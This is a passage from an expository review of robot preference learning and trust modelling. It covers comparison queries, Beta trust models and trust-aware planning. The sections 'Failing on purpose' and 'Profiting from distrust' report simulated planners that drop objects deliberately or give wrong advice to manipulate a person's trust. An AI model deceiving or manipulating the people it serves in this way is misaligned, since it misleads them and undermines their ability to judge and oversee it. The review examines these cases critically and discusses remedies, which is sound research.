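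A single answer provides at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. Sadigh and colleagues treat the possible sets of weights as a volume, and each answer removes some of it by lowering the probability of weights that do not fit. The robot generates the pair of motions whose comparison it expects to remove the most volume. In an autonomous driving task, this method found the right weights faster than learning without choosing the questions.

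Bıyık and colleagues later found a flaw in this criterion. If the two motions are identical, every set of weights predicts each answer with 50% probability, so either answer halves the probability of every set. No pair of motions can remove more than that by Sadigh and colleagues' measure, yet the robot learns nothing because the sets' relative probabilities don't change. The method worked in practice only because the search usually settled on another pair first. Even then, it could produce questions that were nearly impossible to answer, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

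Bıyık and colleagues' robot chooses the question with the highest expected information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H measures uncertainty in bits. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and H(answer | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, w. The best question has an answer that is obvious to the person but that the robot cannot predict.

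In the example with the hurried and the cautious person, the robot initially gives each answer a 50% chance, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Either kind of person would answer "correctly" 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the question provides 0.47 bits of information. If motion B took 4 seconds longer than A and kept 4 decimetres further away, instead of 2 seconds and 2 decimetres, both kinds of people would answer correctly 98% of the time and the question would provide 0.87 bits. A question comparing two identical motions would provide no information.

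Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks, and information gain led to faster learning in all of them. They then tested both with people, 15 in simulated driving and object-tossing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, the researchers also showed participants the final motions, and participants preferred those based on the weights learned through information gain. Participants had ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, so people who have not thought about the features may answer less reliably.

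People also need a way to say that they do not know. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" option, which their model makes more likely when the two rewards are close. This answer can be informative. In the example, the two motions are equally good for someone who gives each decimetre exactly 1 point, so "about equal" suggests that she is less hurried than one of the two people the robot considered and less cautious than the other. A robot that considered only those two people would learn nothing from the answer.

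Comparing two 15-second motions takes a person at least half a minute, and hard or repetitive questions are frustrating. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when every question's cost exceeds its gain. If the person in the example keeps choosing B, the information gain from asking the same question is 0.47 bits the first time, 0.21 the second and 0.04 the third. With a cost of 0.1 bits per question, the robot would stop after two. The stopping rule is optimal for a given cost, but someone still has to set that cost by judging how many bits would justify taking half a minute of the operator's time.

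### Asking which motion people trust more

Preference-based optimisation also uses comparisons, but it searches for good settings directly instead of learning reward weights. The robot estimates how good each combination of settings is, so that the motions people chose rank above those they rejected. It then proposes a new combination, either close to the best one so far or where its estimate is uncertain, and asks for another comparison. De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025), in *How to Capture Human Preference*, used such a method to set up a robot arm from an expert's choices, because a single numerical goal is often difficult to define.

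Campagna and colleagues applied the idea to trust in 2024 by asking people which motion promoted their trust more. They used the same procedure in their 2025 chemical-mixing experiment. The arm carried a beaker to the operator and poured its contents into a beaker that the operator was holding. The researchers told the participants that the chemicals were hazardous, though the beakers really held coarse salt. The robot could adjust three settings:

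- the time it took to reach the pouring position, from 5 to 10 seconds
- the distance it kept from the operator's body, from 52 to 65 centimetres
- the maximum height of its hand, from 26 to 40 centimetres

Fourteen people each completed the task 16 times. They compared the first two motions, then compared each new motion with their favourite so far, giving 15 choices per person and 210 in total. They could ask to see the favourite again if they had forgotten it. The researchers used these choices to train their model to predict trust choices from body movement. They did not test whether people trusted the final motion more than the first, so the experiment shows that the procedure is practical but not that it raises trust.

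Sixteen motions is far fewer than the hundreds of interruptions that some of Floyd and colleagues' searches needed, although the operators in those searches were simulated. A comparison is useful even when both motions are acceptable, whereas an interruption only shows that something has gone wrong. As with Floyd and colleagues' method, though, the robot learns settings for only one task. The choices may also reflect growing familiarity. Someone who is nervous at first may trust the tenth motion more than the second simply because nothing bad has happened in between.

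*Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* used even fewer questions. A four-legged robot learned how each of 25 people liked to shake hands from only 10 two-way choices per person. It could vary the size, frequency, stiffness and duration of the handshake. Even if nobody makes a mistake, ten such choices can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, or about five levels of each setting. The robot can therefore find a handshake that roughly suits someone but cannot fine-tune it.

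Veerappan, Mantovani and colleagues (2025), in *Experience in Engineering Complex Systems*, let people give more informative answers by saying that one option is "much better" than another, or how certain they are. They tested this on standard mathematical problems, robot sealing and human-robot collaboration, and reported a promising improvement over the best existing algorithm.

A robot can also start with a better guess of the user's preferences. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) uses human driving data and simulations to create a virtual decision-maker, whose choices give the car a starting point that it then adapts to the real user. Like Floyd and colleagues' memory of earlier searches, this starting point helps most with people who resemble those in the data.

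### Language and personal profiles

A spoken complaint can resolve some of the ambiguity in a push. If the person says "too close" while she moves the arm, the robot can tell that she is correcting its distance and leave its weights for other features unchanged. It still has to work out how much further away she wants it, and from what. In principle, the robot can use the remark in the same Bayesian update as a push or a choice, but it needs an estimate of how likely people with different weights would be to say it. That likelihood is harder to specify than the one for a choice between two motions, because there is no fixed set of possible remarks and people often say nothing.

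Language models can also guess a person's preferences before that person has reacted to the robot. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 vision-language models, which process both images and text, could do this. They had 20 people fill in a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, experience with robots and trust in them, and kept the 10 whose answers differed most. Each of the 10 looked at 1,800 scenes and chose their favourites from five things a robot could reasonably do. The models had to predict these choices, with or without information from the questionnaire.

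Every model did better with a profile. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, for example, rose from 65.6 to 74.8 on a 100-point score, and Qwen3.5-4B rose from 54.6 to 71.4. The score averages how closely the model's picks overlap with the person's and whether at least one pick is right.

These gains probably overstate how useful the profiles are. Zhang and colleagues reported the profile setting that worked best for each pairing of a person and a model, and the best of several results tends to look good partly by luck. The scoring is also lenient, because participants chose 2.24 of the five actions on average, so a model that always picked all five would score about 77 or more, higher than MiMo-VL-7B-RL with a profile. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models picking more actions rather than better ones.

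Even an unreliable guess can be useful as a prior. If a profile suggests that someone is 70% likely to be cautious, a single choice of motion B raises this to 95% instead of 88%. If a misleading profile puts the probability at 10% for someone who is in fact cautious, the same choice raises it only to 45%, and the robot still considers the person more likely to be hurried. Further choices would correct the mistake, as long as the robot keeps asking and the profile has not given any possibility a probability of zero.

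Large robot policies have to be personalised differently because they have no short list of reward weights that a push could shift. Such a policy is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. An engineer can add a description of the person to the instruction, much as Zhang and colleagues add a profile to the model's input. This requires no retraining, but it works only if the network responds correctly to the description. The engineer could also retrain the network on the person's corrections and choices, but 10 or 15 answers are probably too few to change a large network reliably.

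The following table compares these signals with the interruptions that Floyd and colleagues used. A robot can combine several signals, for example by starting from a profile, asking a few questions and then learning from corrections as it works.

| Signal | What the person does | What the robot learns | Effort for the person | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Stops the robot | That its current behaviour may be unacceptable | Low each time, but the robot may need hundreds | What was wrong, and whether the robot caused it |
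| Physical correction | Pushes the arm onto another path | Which features should count for more or less | Moderate, and the person must be within reach | Which of the changes she meant to make |
| Choice between two motions | Watches both and picks one | Which reward weights fit the choice | Moderate, since each question takes time | Whether the choice shows a preference or a mistake |
| Choice of the more trusted motion | Repeats the task and compares each motion with the favourite so far | Good settings for one task | High, with 16 rounds in Campagna and colleagues' experiment | Whether the motion or growing familiarity raised trust |
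| Spoken or written remark | Says what is wrong | Which feature to change, and in which direction | Low | What the words mean, and how large a change she wants |
| Personal profile | Fills in a questionnaire in advance | A first guess at her preferences | 78 items, once, in Zhang and colleagues' study | Whether people with similar profiles want the same things |

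## Estimating trust and separating it from preference

A person's choice is harder to interpret when a robot has advised her first. She may follow the advice because she would have made the same choice anyway, or because she trusts the robot to know better. If the robot assumes that she prefers whatever advice she accepts, it will learn the wrong preferences when she accepts the advice only out of trust.

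Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this problem in a simulated mission in which a participant searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a robot advises the participant whether to send in an armoured robot as a shield. The shield prevents injury but takes about 15 seconds to arrive. Someone who accepts the advice to go in without it may be in a hurry. She may also be cautious but reasonably assume that the robot has good reason to expect an empty building, since it has information about the sites that she lacks.

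To tell these two people apart, the robot needs to know how much each trusts it. Counting rejections the way Floyd and colleagues count interruptions would not help, because it would treat a person who trusts the robot but disagrees with it the same as one who distrusts it.

### Trust as a record of successes and failures

One approach is to estimate trust from how well the robot has performed. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over all levels of trust between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers fix its shape: G, which grows with good experiences, and B, which grows with bad ones. The robot uses the mean as its estimate:

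trust = G / (G + B)

Each success adds a fixed amount to G, and each failure adds a fixed amount to B. Both amounts differ from person to person. Suppose someone starts with G at 6 and B at 4, so her trust is 6/10, or 0.60. If a success adds 1 to G, her trust rises to 7/11, or 0.64. If she instead sees a failure that adds 2 to B, her trust falls to 6/12, or 0.50.

The same events matter less as experience builds up. With G at 60 and B at 40, trust is again 0.60, but the success would raise it only to 0.604 and the failure would lower it only to 0.588. This fits earlier experiments in which trust settled down over repeated interactions. If the robot succeeds a constant fraction r of the time, trust settles at

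(r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

where s and f are the amounts for a success and a failure. For the person in the example and a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, this is 0.67, however much she trusted it at first. It would be 0.80 only if successes and failures counted equally. If trust means the success rate a person expects, the model therefore predicts that people who take failures harder will end up with undertrust.

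Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones detected threats with 70 to 90% reliability, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's ratings using typical values from the other 38 people, that person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25th trial. The model can predict trust from few ratings, but Guo and Yang did not test it without any.

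For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. Guo and Yang also identified two groups who behaved differently: "oscillators", whose trust ratings swung too much to predict well, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout.

The model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, but a robot that learns preferences should improve. Because the model only adds up successes and failures, their order makes no difference. For the person in the example, ten failures and ten successes give a trust of 16/40, or 0.40, whichever come first. Most people would presumably trust the robot more if it had improved than if it had got worse.

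### OPTIMo and finer timescales

Xu had earlier developed OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), which also accounts for the supervisor's actions. It divides the interaction into short windows, for example of five seconds. In each window, it adjusts its estimate of trust based on how well the robot has just performed, then corrects the estimate using the supervisor's reactions.

OPTIMo treats a supervisor taking over the steering as evidence that trust is low or has just dropped. Unlike Floyd and colleagues' robot, it also allows for the possibility that some supervisors intervene a lot by habit, and that others take over because they want the robot to follow a different road or coastline. Supervisors can also press buttons to report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Several participants in Xu's experiment admitted to pressing the wrong button in haste,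 so the model includes a chance of error in these reports.

Xu's data also suggest that interventions alone are not enough to track trust. When participants repeated the same tasks, they intervened about as often as the first time, but their trust ratings changed noticeably.

Guo and Yang reported an error of 0.139 for OPTIMo, almost twice that of their own model. But they had modified OPTIMo to use only the robot's performance and ignore interventions, so this was not a fair test of the model as Xu designed it.

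The Beta model updates trust only when a task ends. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) changes it to update at every step. In the experiment, a robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. A person first guided the arm through the task by hand, and the robot used these demonstrations to learn a reward function that scored each step between −1 and 1. Steps that score above a threshold add to G, and the others add to B. A discount factor gradually reduces the influence of older steps.

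This version did worse than the original in the first two of five test runs, with errors of 9.3 and 0.9 percentage points against 5.6 and 0.1. It did much better in the last three, with errors of 8.9, 3.5 and 0.2 points against 19.2, 18.6 and 18.2.

This is weak evidence, because all five runs came from one participant, a 25-year-old man with experience with robots. He reported high distrust after each of the last three runs, so most of the advantage comes from following a single fall in trust. The discount factor might explain that just as well as the finer timescale does. He also rated his trust only at the end of each run, so his ratings don't test the estimates within a run, which are the main purpose of the method.

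Dagdanov and colleagues fitted weights of 3.79 for successes and 4.54 for failures, and interpret the difference as a sign that failures affect trust more. But their formula multiplies the success weight by the reward and the failure weight by the exponential of the reward's size, so a successful step with a reward of 0.5 adds 1.9 to G, while a failed step with a reward of −0.5 adds 7.5 to B. Much of this asymmetry comes from the formula, regardless of how the participant felt.

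### When advice counts as a success

People usually agree on whether a tile has arrived, but they may disagree on whether the robot was right to advise against the shield. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, counted advice as a success if following it gave a higher reward than doing the opposite, given what was actually in the house. In their study, 45 participants each searched 100 houses, and a Beta model with this definition predicted the participants' trust ratings with an average error of 0.127.

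Bhat and Shi use each person's own reward weights in this definition. Health has a weight h between 0 and 1, and time has a weight of 1 − h. In the simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) gave an injury and the delay caused by the shield a penalty of 10 each before weighting. The weighted penalty is then 10 × h for an injury and 10 × (1 − h) for using the shield. The following table applies these penalties to a hurried person with a health weight of 0.2 and a cautious person with a health weight of 0.8.

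| Advice | Threat in the building? | Hurried person (h = 0.2) | Cautious person (h = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No | Success | Success |
| No shield | Yes | Success | Failure |
| Shield | No | Failure | Failure |
| Shield | Yes | Failure | Success |

The same advice can therefore raise one person's trust and lower another's, but only when there is a threat. If the hurried person goes in without the shield and gets hurt, the model still counts the advice as a success, because she minds the injury less than the delay. If either person uses the shield and finds no threat, the model counts the advice as a failure, even if a threat was very likely.

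This makes the robot's task circular. It must estimate a person's preferences to judge how its advice affected her trust, and estimate her trust to infer her preferences from her choices. Bhat and Shi's learning robots update both estimates during the mission, helped by the trust ratings that participants give on a slider after every site.

### Two ways to accept, one way to reject

In the 2022 study, Bhat and colleagues assumed that a person accepts advice with a probability equal to her trust and otherwise does the opposite. If that were true, her choices would depend only on her trust, and the robot could learn nothing from them about her preferences.

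Bhat and Shi's model gives the person a mind of her own. With probability t, which equals her current trust, she simply follows the advice. Otherwise she decides for herself according to the noisy-choice model, and may still choose what the robot recommended. If q is the probability that she would choose that action unaided, then

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) × q

P(reject) = (1 − t) × (1 − q)

A person can accept a robot's advice because she trusts the robot or because she agrees with the advice, but she rejects it only if she decides for herself and disagrees.

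Only q depends on her health weight, so the robot learns about the weight through q. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each possible weight:

- after an acceptance, new P(h) ∝ (t + (1 − t) × q_h) × old P(h)
- after a rejection, new P(h) ∝ (1 − t) × (1 − q_h) × old P(h)

Here q_h is the value of q for someone with health weight h. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so they add up to 1.

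Suppose there is a 60% chance of a threat, and the robot advises going in without the shield. It considers the hurried and the cautious person equally likely. Without the shield, the expected reward is −0.6 × 10 × h, and with the shield it is −10 × (1 − h). This gives −1.2 and −8 for the hurried person, and −4.8 and −2 for the cautious one. With a rationality coefficient of 1, their probabilities of going in without the shield unaided are

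q_0.2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−6.8)) = 0.999

q_0.8 = 1 / (1 + exp(2.8)) = 0.057

If the person rejects the advice, the probability that she is cautious becomes

((1 − t) × 0.943) / ((1 − t) × 0.943 + (1 − t) × 0.001) = 99.9%

The factor 1 − t cancels, so the result is the same at any level of trust below 1. This is because a rejection shows that she decided for herself, however likely she was to do so.

An acceptance is different, because trust does not cancel. If her trust is 0.5, the probability that she is hurried rises from 50% to

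(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999) / ((0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999) + (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.057)) = 65%

If her trust is 0.9, it rises only to 52%.

| Trust | Hurried person accepts | Cautious person accepts | Probability of "hurried" after an acceptance | Probability of "cautious" after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 6% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 53% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99.99% | 91% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

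The more a person trusts the robot, the less it can learn from her agreement about what she wants, so it learns most when the disbelievers, who trust it least, agree. If the same situation came up repeatedly and a person's trust stayed at 0.5, five acceptances would make the robot more than 95% sure that she was hurried. At a trust of 0.9 it would need 30, or three quarters of a 40-site mission.

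A robot that misjudges trust will also misjudge preferences. Suppose a cautious person's trust is 0.9, but the robot believes it is 0.5. She accepts the advice to go without the shield 91% of the time, so there is a 61% chance that she accepts it five times in a row. After five acceptances, the robot would be 96% sure that she is hurried. If it had known her true trust, it would be only 62% sure.

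The robot can reduce this confusion by comparing her reactions to different advice. Trust makes a person more likely to accept any advice, while a preference makes her more likely to accept one kind than the other. At a trust of 0.5, the cautious person accepts "no shield" 53% of the time and "shield" 97% of the time. At 0.9, she accepts them 91% and 99% of the time. The robot can infer her preference from the gap, but the gap shrinks from 44 percentage points to 9 as her trust rises, so the robot must observe more of her choices to detect it.

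The model probably gives too much weight to a rejection. With these costs, a hurried person who decides for herself would use the shield only about once in 900 times. After 30 acceptances at a trust of 0.9, a single rejection would therefore move the robot's estimate from a 95% probability that she is hurried to a 98% probability that she is cautious, even though she might only have pressed the wrong key. OPTIMo allows for similar mistakes when people report changes in trust, and a comparable error term would reduce the effect of one rejection on this model.

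It is also unclear how often people follow advice out of trust. Bhat and colleagues (2024) found that participants made very similar decisions with three robots that gave different advice. They suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. If so, participants mostly accepted advice because they agreed with it, and their acceptances revealed more about their preferences than the model assumes.

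### Estimating trust from body movement

Choices reflect both trust and preference, so evidence of trust from another source would help separate the two. Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, found that heart rate and skin temperature differed between trust and distrust, and that voice and facial expressions could also indicate trust.

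Campagna and colleagues looked for such evidence in body movement. For each of the 210 comparisons in their chemical-mixing experiment, they calculated how the operator's behaviour changed between the favourite motion and the new one. The model that predicted operators' choices with 84% accuracy used these changes as inputs, along with the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path.

The two strongest signs were reaction time and attention to the task. Reaction time was the delay between the robot starting to move and the operator lifting the beaker. The researchers estimated attention from the direction of the operator's head. Across the group, operators tended to prefer a new motion when they looked at the task less, perhaps because they felt less need to watch. One participant followed this pattern strongly, but another showed more trust when paying more attention. Both reacted faster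 when they showed more trust. Each person made only 15 choices, so these individual patterns are uncertain, but they suggest that a robot could misread someone if it applied the average pattern to everyone.

The 84% figure is probably too high, because the test data very likely included synthetic samples. The researchers thought 210 comparisons were too few to train on, so they generated another 630 synthetic ones. They drew each measurement at random from a bell curve fitted to the real data, and labelled each synthetic comparison by a majority vote of the five most similar real ones. They then created more artificial samples to balance the two possible answers. The paper describes all this as preparation before they split the data for training and testing.

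If so, at least three quarters of the test cases were synthetic rather than choices people had made. The synthetic cases were also unusually easy to predict, because a simple rule had labelled them. The winning model combined the votes of three methods, one of which classifies cases by their nearest neighbours, much as the labelling rule did. If the model got 90% of the synthetic cases right, for example, it needed only about 66% of the real ones to reach 84% overall. Real comparisons in the test set could also have influenced the labels of synthetic ones in the training set. Campagna and colleagues report that the main signs looked similar but less distinct without the synthetic data, but they give no accuracy for that version.

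They also do not report testing the model on anyone whose data was left out of training. The training and test sets had the same proportions of the two answers, but the participants were not separated, so the model could learn an operator's habits from some of her choices and use them to predict the rest. The 84% does not show how well the model would work for a new operator. To find out, the researchers would have to train it on 13 of the 14 participants, test it on the real choices of the remaining one, and repeat this for each participant. Guo and Yang's test was closer to this, because they predicted each person's ratings using typical values from other people, although they also used some of that person's own ratings.

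Even an accurate version of the model would not fully separate trust from preference, because it learns from people's choices between motions. An operator who likes brisk movements may also react more quickly to them, and the model would treat the quicker reaction as a sign of trust.

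## Choosing actions that affect a person's trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can also predict how its next action will change that trust, and how she will behave as a result. Trust-aware planning uses both predictions to choose actions. The robot treats trust as part of the state, which is the set of facts it plans with, and gives each action a value:

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

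γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because the next state includes the person's trust, an action that earns little now can still have the highest value if it leads her to let the robot do more later.

The planner needs a model of how trust changes, such as Guo and Yang's Beta model, and a model of how people act at each level of trust. It also needs a reward function. Bhat and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most work on trust-aware planning assumes that the robot and the person have the same reward function and that the robot knows it, so this work does not address how to learn the person's preferences.

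### Starting with the safe objects

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents such a planner, the trust-POMDP, for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the robot cannot observe the whole state. The arm can observe which objects are still on the table, but not how much the person trusts it. It therefore keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities during the task.

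The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or stops it and moves the object herself. The team's score depends on the object and the outcome:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

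In the model, the person follows a noisy-choice rule:

P(let the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b × r_success + (1 − b) × r_failure)))

Here b is the probability she gives to the robot succeeding, which depends on her trust, and the two r values come from the table. If b is 60% for every object, she lets the robot take a bottle 65% of the time but the glass only 14% of the time. If b rises to 90%, the figures are 71% and 86%. (The figure for the bottle stays low because so little is at stake that the model makes her choice close to random.)

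This explains why the robot starts with the bottles. If it never drops anything, reaching for the glass earns 0.4 points on average when b is 60% and 2.6 points when b is 90%. Reaching for a bottle earns almost the same at both values, so the robot loses little by using the bottles to build trust first.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the longer account of this work, reports fitting the model to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures. But the evidence that including trust improves predictions of people's choices was thin. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was −153.4 with trust in the model and −156.4 without it. The version with trust has at least three more parameters to fit, and a standard penalty for them would roughly cancel that gain.

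Chen and colleagues then compared a robot using the planner with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. Both robots always succeeded, but participants did not know that they would. The trust-aware robot earned more points with 201 people online (by 0.4 standard deviations) and with 20 people who worked with a real arm (by 1.5). Nobody in the second group stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and participants stopped it from taking the glass 71% less often than they stopped the other robot.

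However, trust rose about equally with both robots. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, so the robot that began with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it continue. The planner did better because it reached for the glass at a better time. The experiment also did not test a robot that followed a fixed order from the safest object to the riskiest. Such a robot might have done about as well without estimating trust.

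### Failing on purpose

A robot that is likely to break a glass should act so that the person stops it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* simulates a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets the robot try, and none if the person takes over. The planner therefore makes the robot reach for the glass first, while trust is still low and the person is more likely to take over.

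The researchers next allowed the robot to fail deliberately, and cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 so that the robot would lose 0.9 points instead of 3 by dropping all three. The robot began with the can to test how much the person trusted it. If she stopped it, her trust was already low, and the robot soon moved on to the glass. If she let it continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose to lower her trust before reaching for the glass.

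This calibrates her trust about the glass, but it also teaches her that the robot cannot hold a bottle, which is false. The plan works because the model represents trust as a single number, so a dropped bottle makes her expect the robot to break the glass too. A robot that could speak might tell her that it will probably drop the glass. The researchers' arm could not speak, and they doubt a warning is always enough. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel when Autopilot is on, but a driver may ignore this after thousands of miles without trouble.

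The researchers did not test deliberate failure with people. In 10,000 simulated runs, the plan scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for a planner that maximised trust instead of points. The difference is 0.1 standard deviations, which is a small benefit for a plan that involves deceiving someone about the bottles.

### Profiting from distrust

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a planner may also lower trust when the robot's information is good. Their simulated mission resembles Bhat and Shi's, but the person searches 15 sites and the robot advises her whether to put on heavy protective gear. She follows the advice with a probability equal to her trust. Guo and colleagues compared two models of what she does when she doesn't follow it. In the disuse model, she ignores the advice and decides for herself. In the reverse-psychology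 model, she does the opposite.

They gave health a weight of 1 and time a weight of 0.2, which makes the total cost of each outcome

| | Wears gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Suppose the robot is certain that the next two sites are safe, so the right advice is "no gear". If the person's trust is t and she follows the reverse-psychology model, the expected costs at a site are

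- right advice: 6 × t + 50 × (1 − t)
- wrong advice: 50 × t + 6 × (1 − t)

At a trust of 0.9, the right advice has an expected loss of 10.4 and the wrong advice 45.6. At a trust of 0.1, these figures swap, and the robot gets the best result by deliberately recommending gear that the person does not need. If people behaved like this, a thoroughly distrusted robot could control them as precisely as a thoroughly trusted one.

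At a trust of 0.5, either piece of advice has a cost of 28, so the choice depends on what happens at the second site. In the simulations, a success added 10 to the person's good experiences and a failure added 20 to her bad ones. If she starts with 50 of each, the right advice raises her trust to 60/110, or 0.55, and the wrong advice lowers it to 50/120, or 0.42. The cost at the second site is then 26.0 if the robot keeps giving the right advice and 24.3 if it keeps giving the wrong advice. The planner therefore chooses to mislead her from the start, because a failure changes her trust more than a success does and so makes her predictable sooner.

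Guo and colleagues call this manipulation. In their simulations, missions that started with trust at 0.33 scored −768 on average, better than the −798 for missions that started at 0.67. Trust in the first group ended at 0.22. The result depends on the robot correctly modelling how people respond to its advice. When the planner assumed reverse psychology but the simulated person merely ignored advice she distrusted, the score fell to −809, compared with −711 for a planner with the correct model.

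Guo and colleagues cite research that found reverse psychology between people, but they did not test whether people treat robots this way. Bhat and colleagues' 2022 planner also assumed reverse psychology, but it included a reward for gaining trust, so their experiment does not show what the planner would have done without that reward.

### Rewarding trust or changing the model

The reward that Guo and colleagues proposed is a bonus that shrinks during the mission:

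reward at site k = task reward + λ(k) × (1 if trust rises, otherwise 0)

The bonus λ(k) is set to 80 / (1 + exp(0.5 × k)), which is 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. In the example, the bonus at the first site outweighs the 1.7 points the robot would save by misleading the person. The bonus is almost zero at the last site, where a distrusted robot still gives the wrong advice.

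The bonus lowered the average score only slightly, from −798 to −801, when trust started at 0.67. When trust started at 0.33, the bonus lowered the score from −768 to −833, and trust still ended at only 0.35.

The other remedy is to plan with the disuse model. Under this model, a person who ignores the robot acts the same whatever it says, so its advice matters only when she follows it. In the example, this makes the right advice 44 points better. Bhat and colleagues planned this way in 2024, using Bhat and Shi's model of how people respond to advice.

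A planner with the disuse model may still put a higher value on being distrusted than on being trusted if the person has better information than the robot, as Guo and colleagues found when they reversed who knew more. The change also works by altering what the robot assumes about people, so if someone does use reverse psychology, the planner gives her honest advice and gets a worse result, −878 instead of −768 when trust starts low. A designer who wants honest advice regardless of how people react would have to require it directly.

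### A limit on lost performance

The size of the trust bonus in the 2021 work was a matter of judgement. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed a bonus with a limit on how much task performance it can cost. They used potential-based reward shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score, and the robot receives an extra reward whenever the state changes:

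extra reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

When the robot adds up these rewards over N rounds, with the usual discounting, everything in between cancels out and leaves

γ^N × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first state is the same for every plan, so only the final state matters. A robot therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly losing trust and winning it back.

The same cancellation gives the limit. The robot picks the plan with the highest total of task reward and extra reward. It will give up task reward only if the extra reward makes up for it, so

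lost task reward ≤ γ^N × (expected Φ at the end of the chosen plan − expected Φ at the end of the best plan for the task)

If the designer keeps the scores of the possible final states close enough together, the right-hand side cannot exceed a chosen limit, ε. Guo and colleagues made Φ proportional to the person's good experiences with the robot, so each success is worth ε / N points, discounted to the start of the mission.

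In the two-site example with γ at 0.9, misleading the person saves 1.5 points. With ε at 2, two pieces of correct advice earn 2 extra points, so the robot is honest and loses 1.5 points of task reward, which is within the limit. With ε at 1, the same advice earns only 1 extra point, so the robot still misleads her.

The guarantee is that the expected task reward is within ε of the best possible. It does not ensure that trust rises or that the advice is honest, and it holds only if the robot's models of the person are correct.

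In simulations with people who used reverse psychology, a limit of 30 made the robot give honest advice at somewhat lower levels of trust than it did without the extra reward. The robot needed a limit of 300 to be honest in most cases. This is a lot to risk, since a site cost about 50 points on average in the 2021 simulations, which used the same costs. Guo and colleagues also note that the potential could reward changes that bring trust closer to a target, instead of always rewarding increases. That would suit calibrated trust better, although the designer would need to know the right target.

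### When people take advantage of a robot that gives way

People who share a road or a corridor with a robot may take advantage of it if they learn that it always gives way. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which participants took the right of way from a self-driving car in a simplified driving task. They repeated this less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them.

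A more assertive robot may not solve the problem for long. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met an autonomous car 36 times. The car chose its moves to make them slow down, using a fixed model of how they would respond. At first they yielded, but by the end they had learned to anticipate the car, and more of them drove past it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports the same pattern for other planners that use a fixed model of the person.

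Sagheb and colleagues responded by building a drone designed to keep people unsure whether it would avoid a collision. In an experiment with 11 people, this drone had to back away from them less during 25 crossings than a predictable drone did. The researchers did not measure trust, but it is hard to see how people could trust such a drone.

### The BAIT controller

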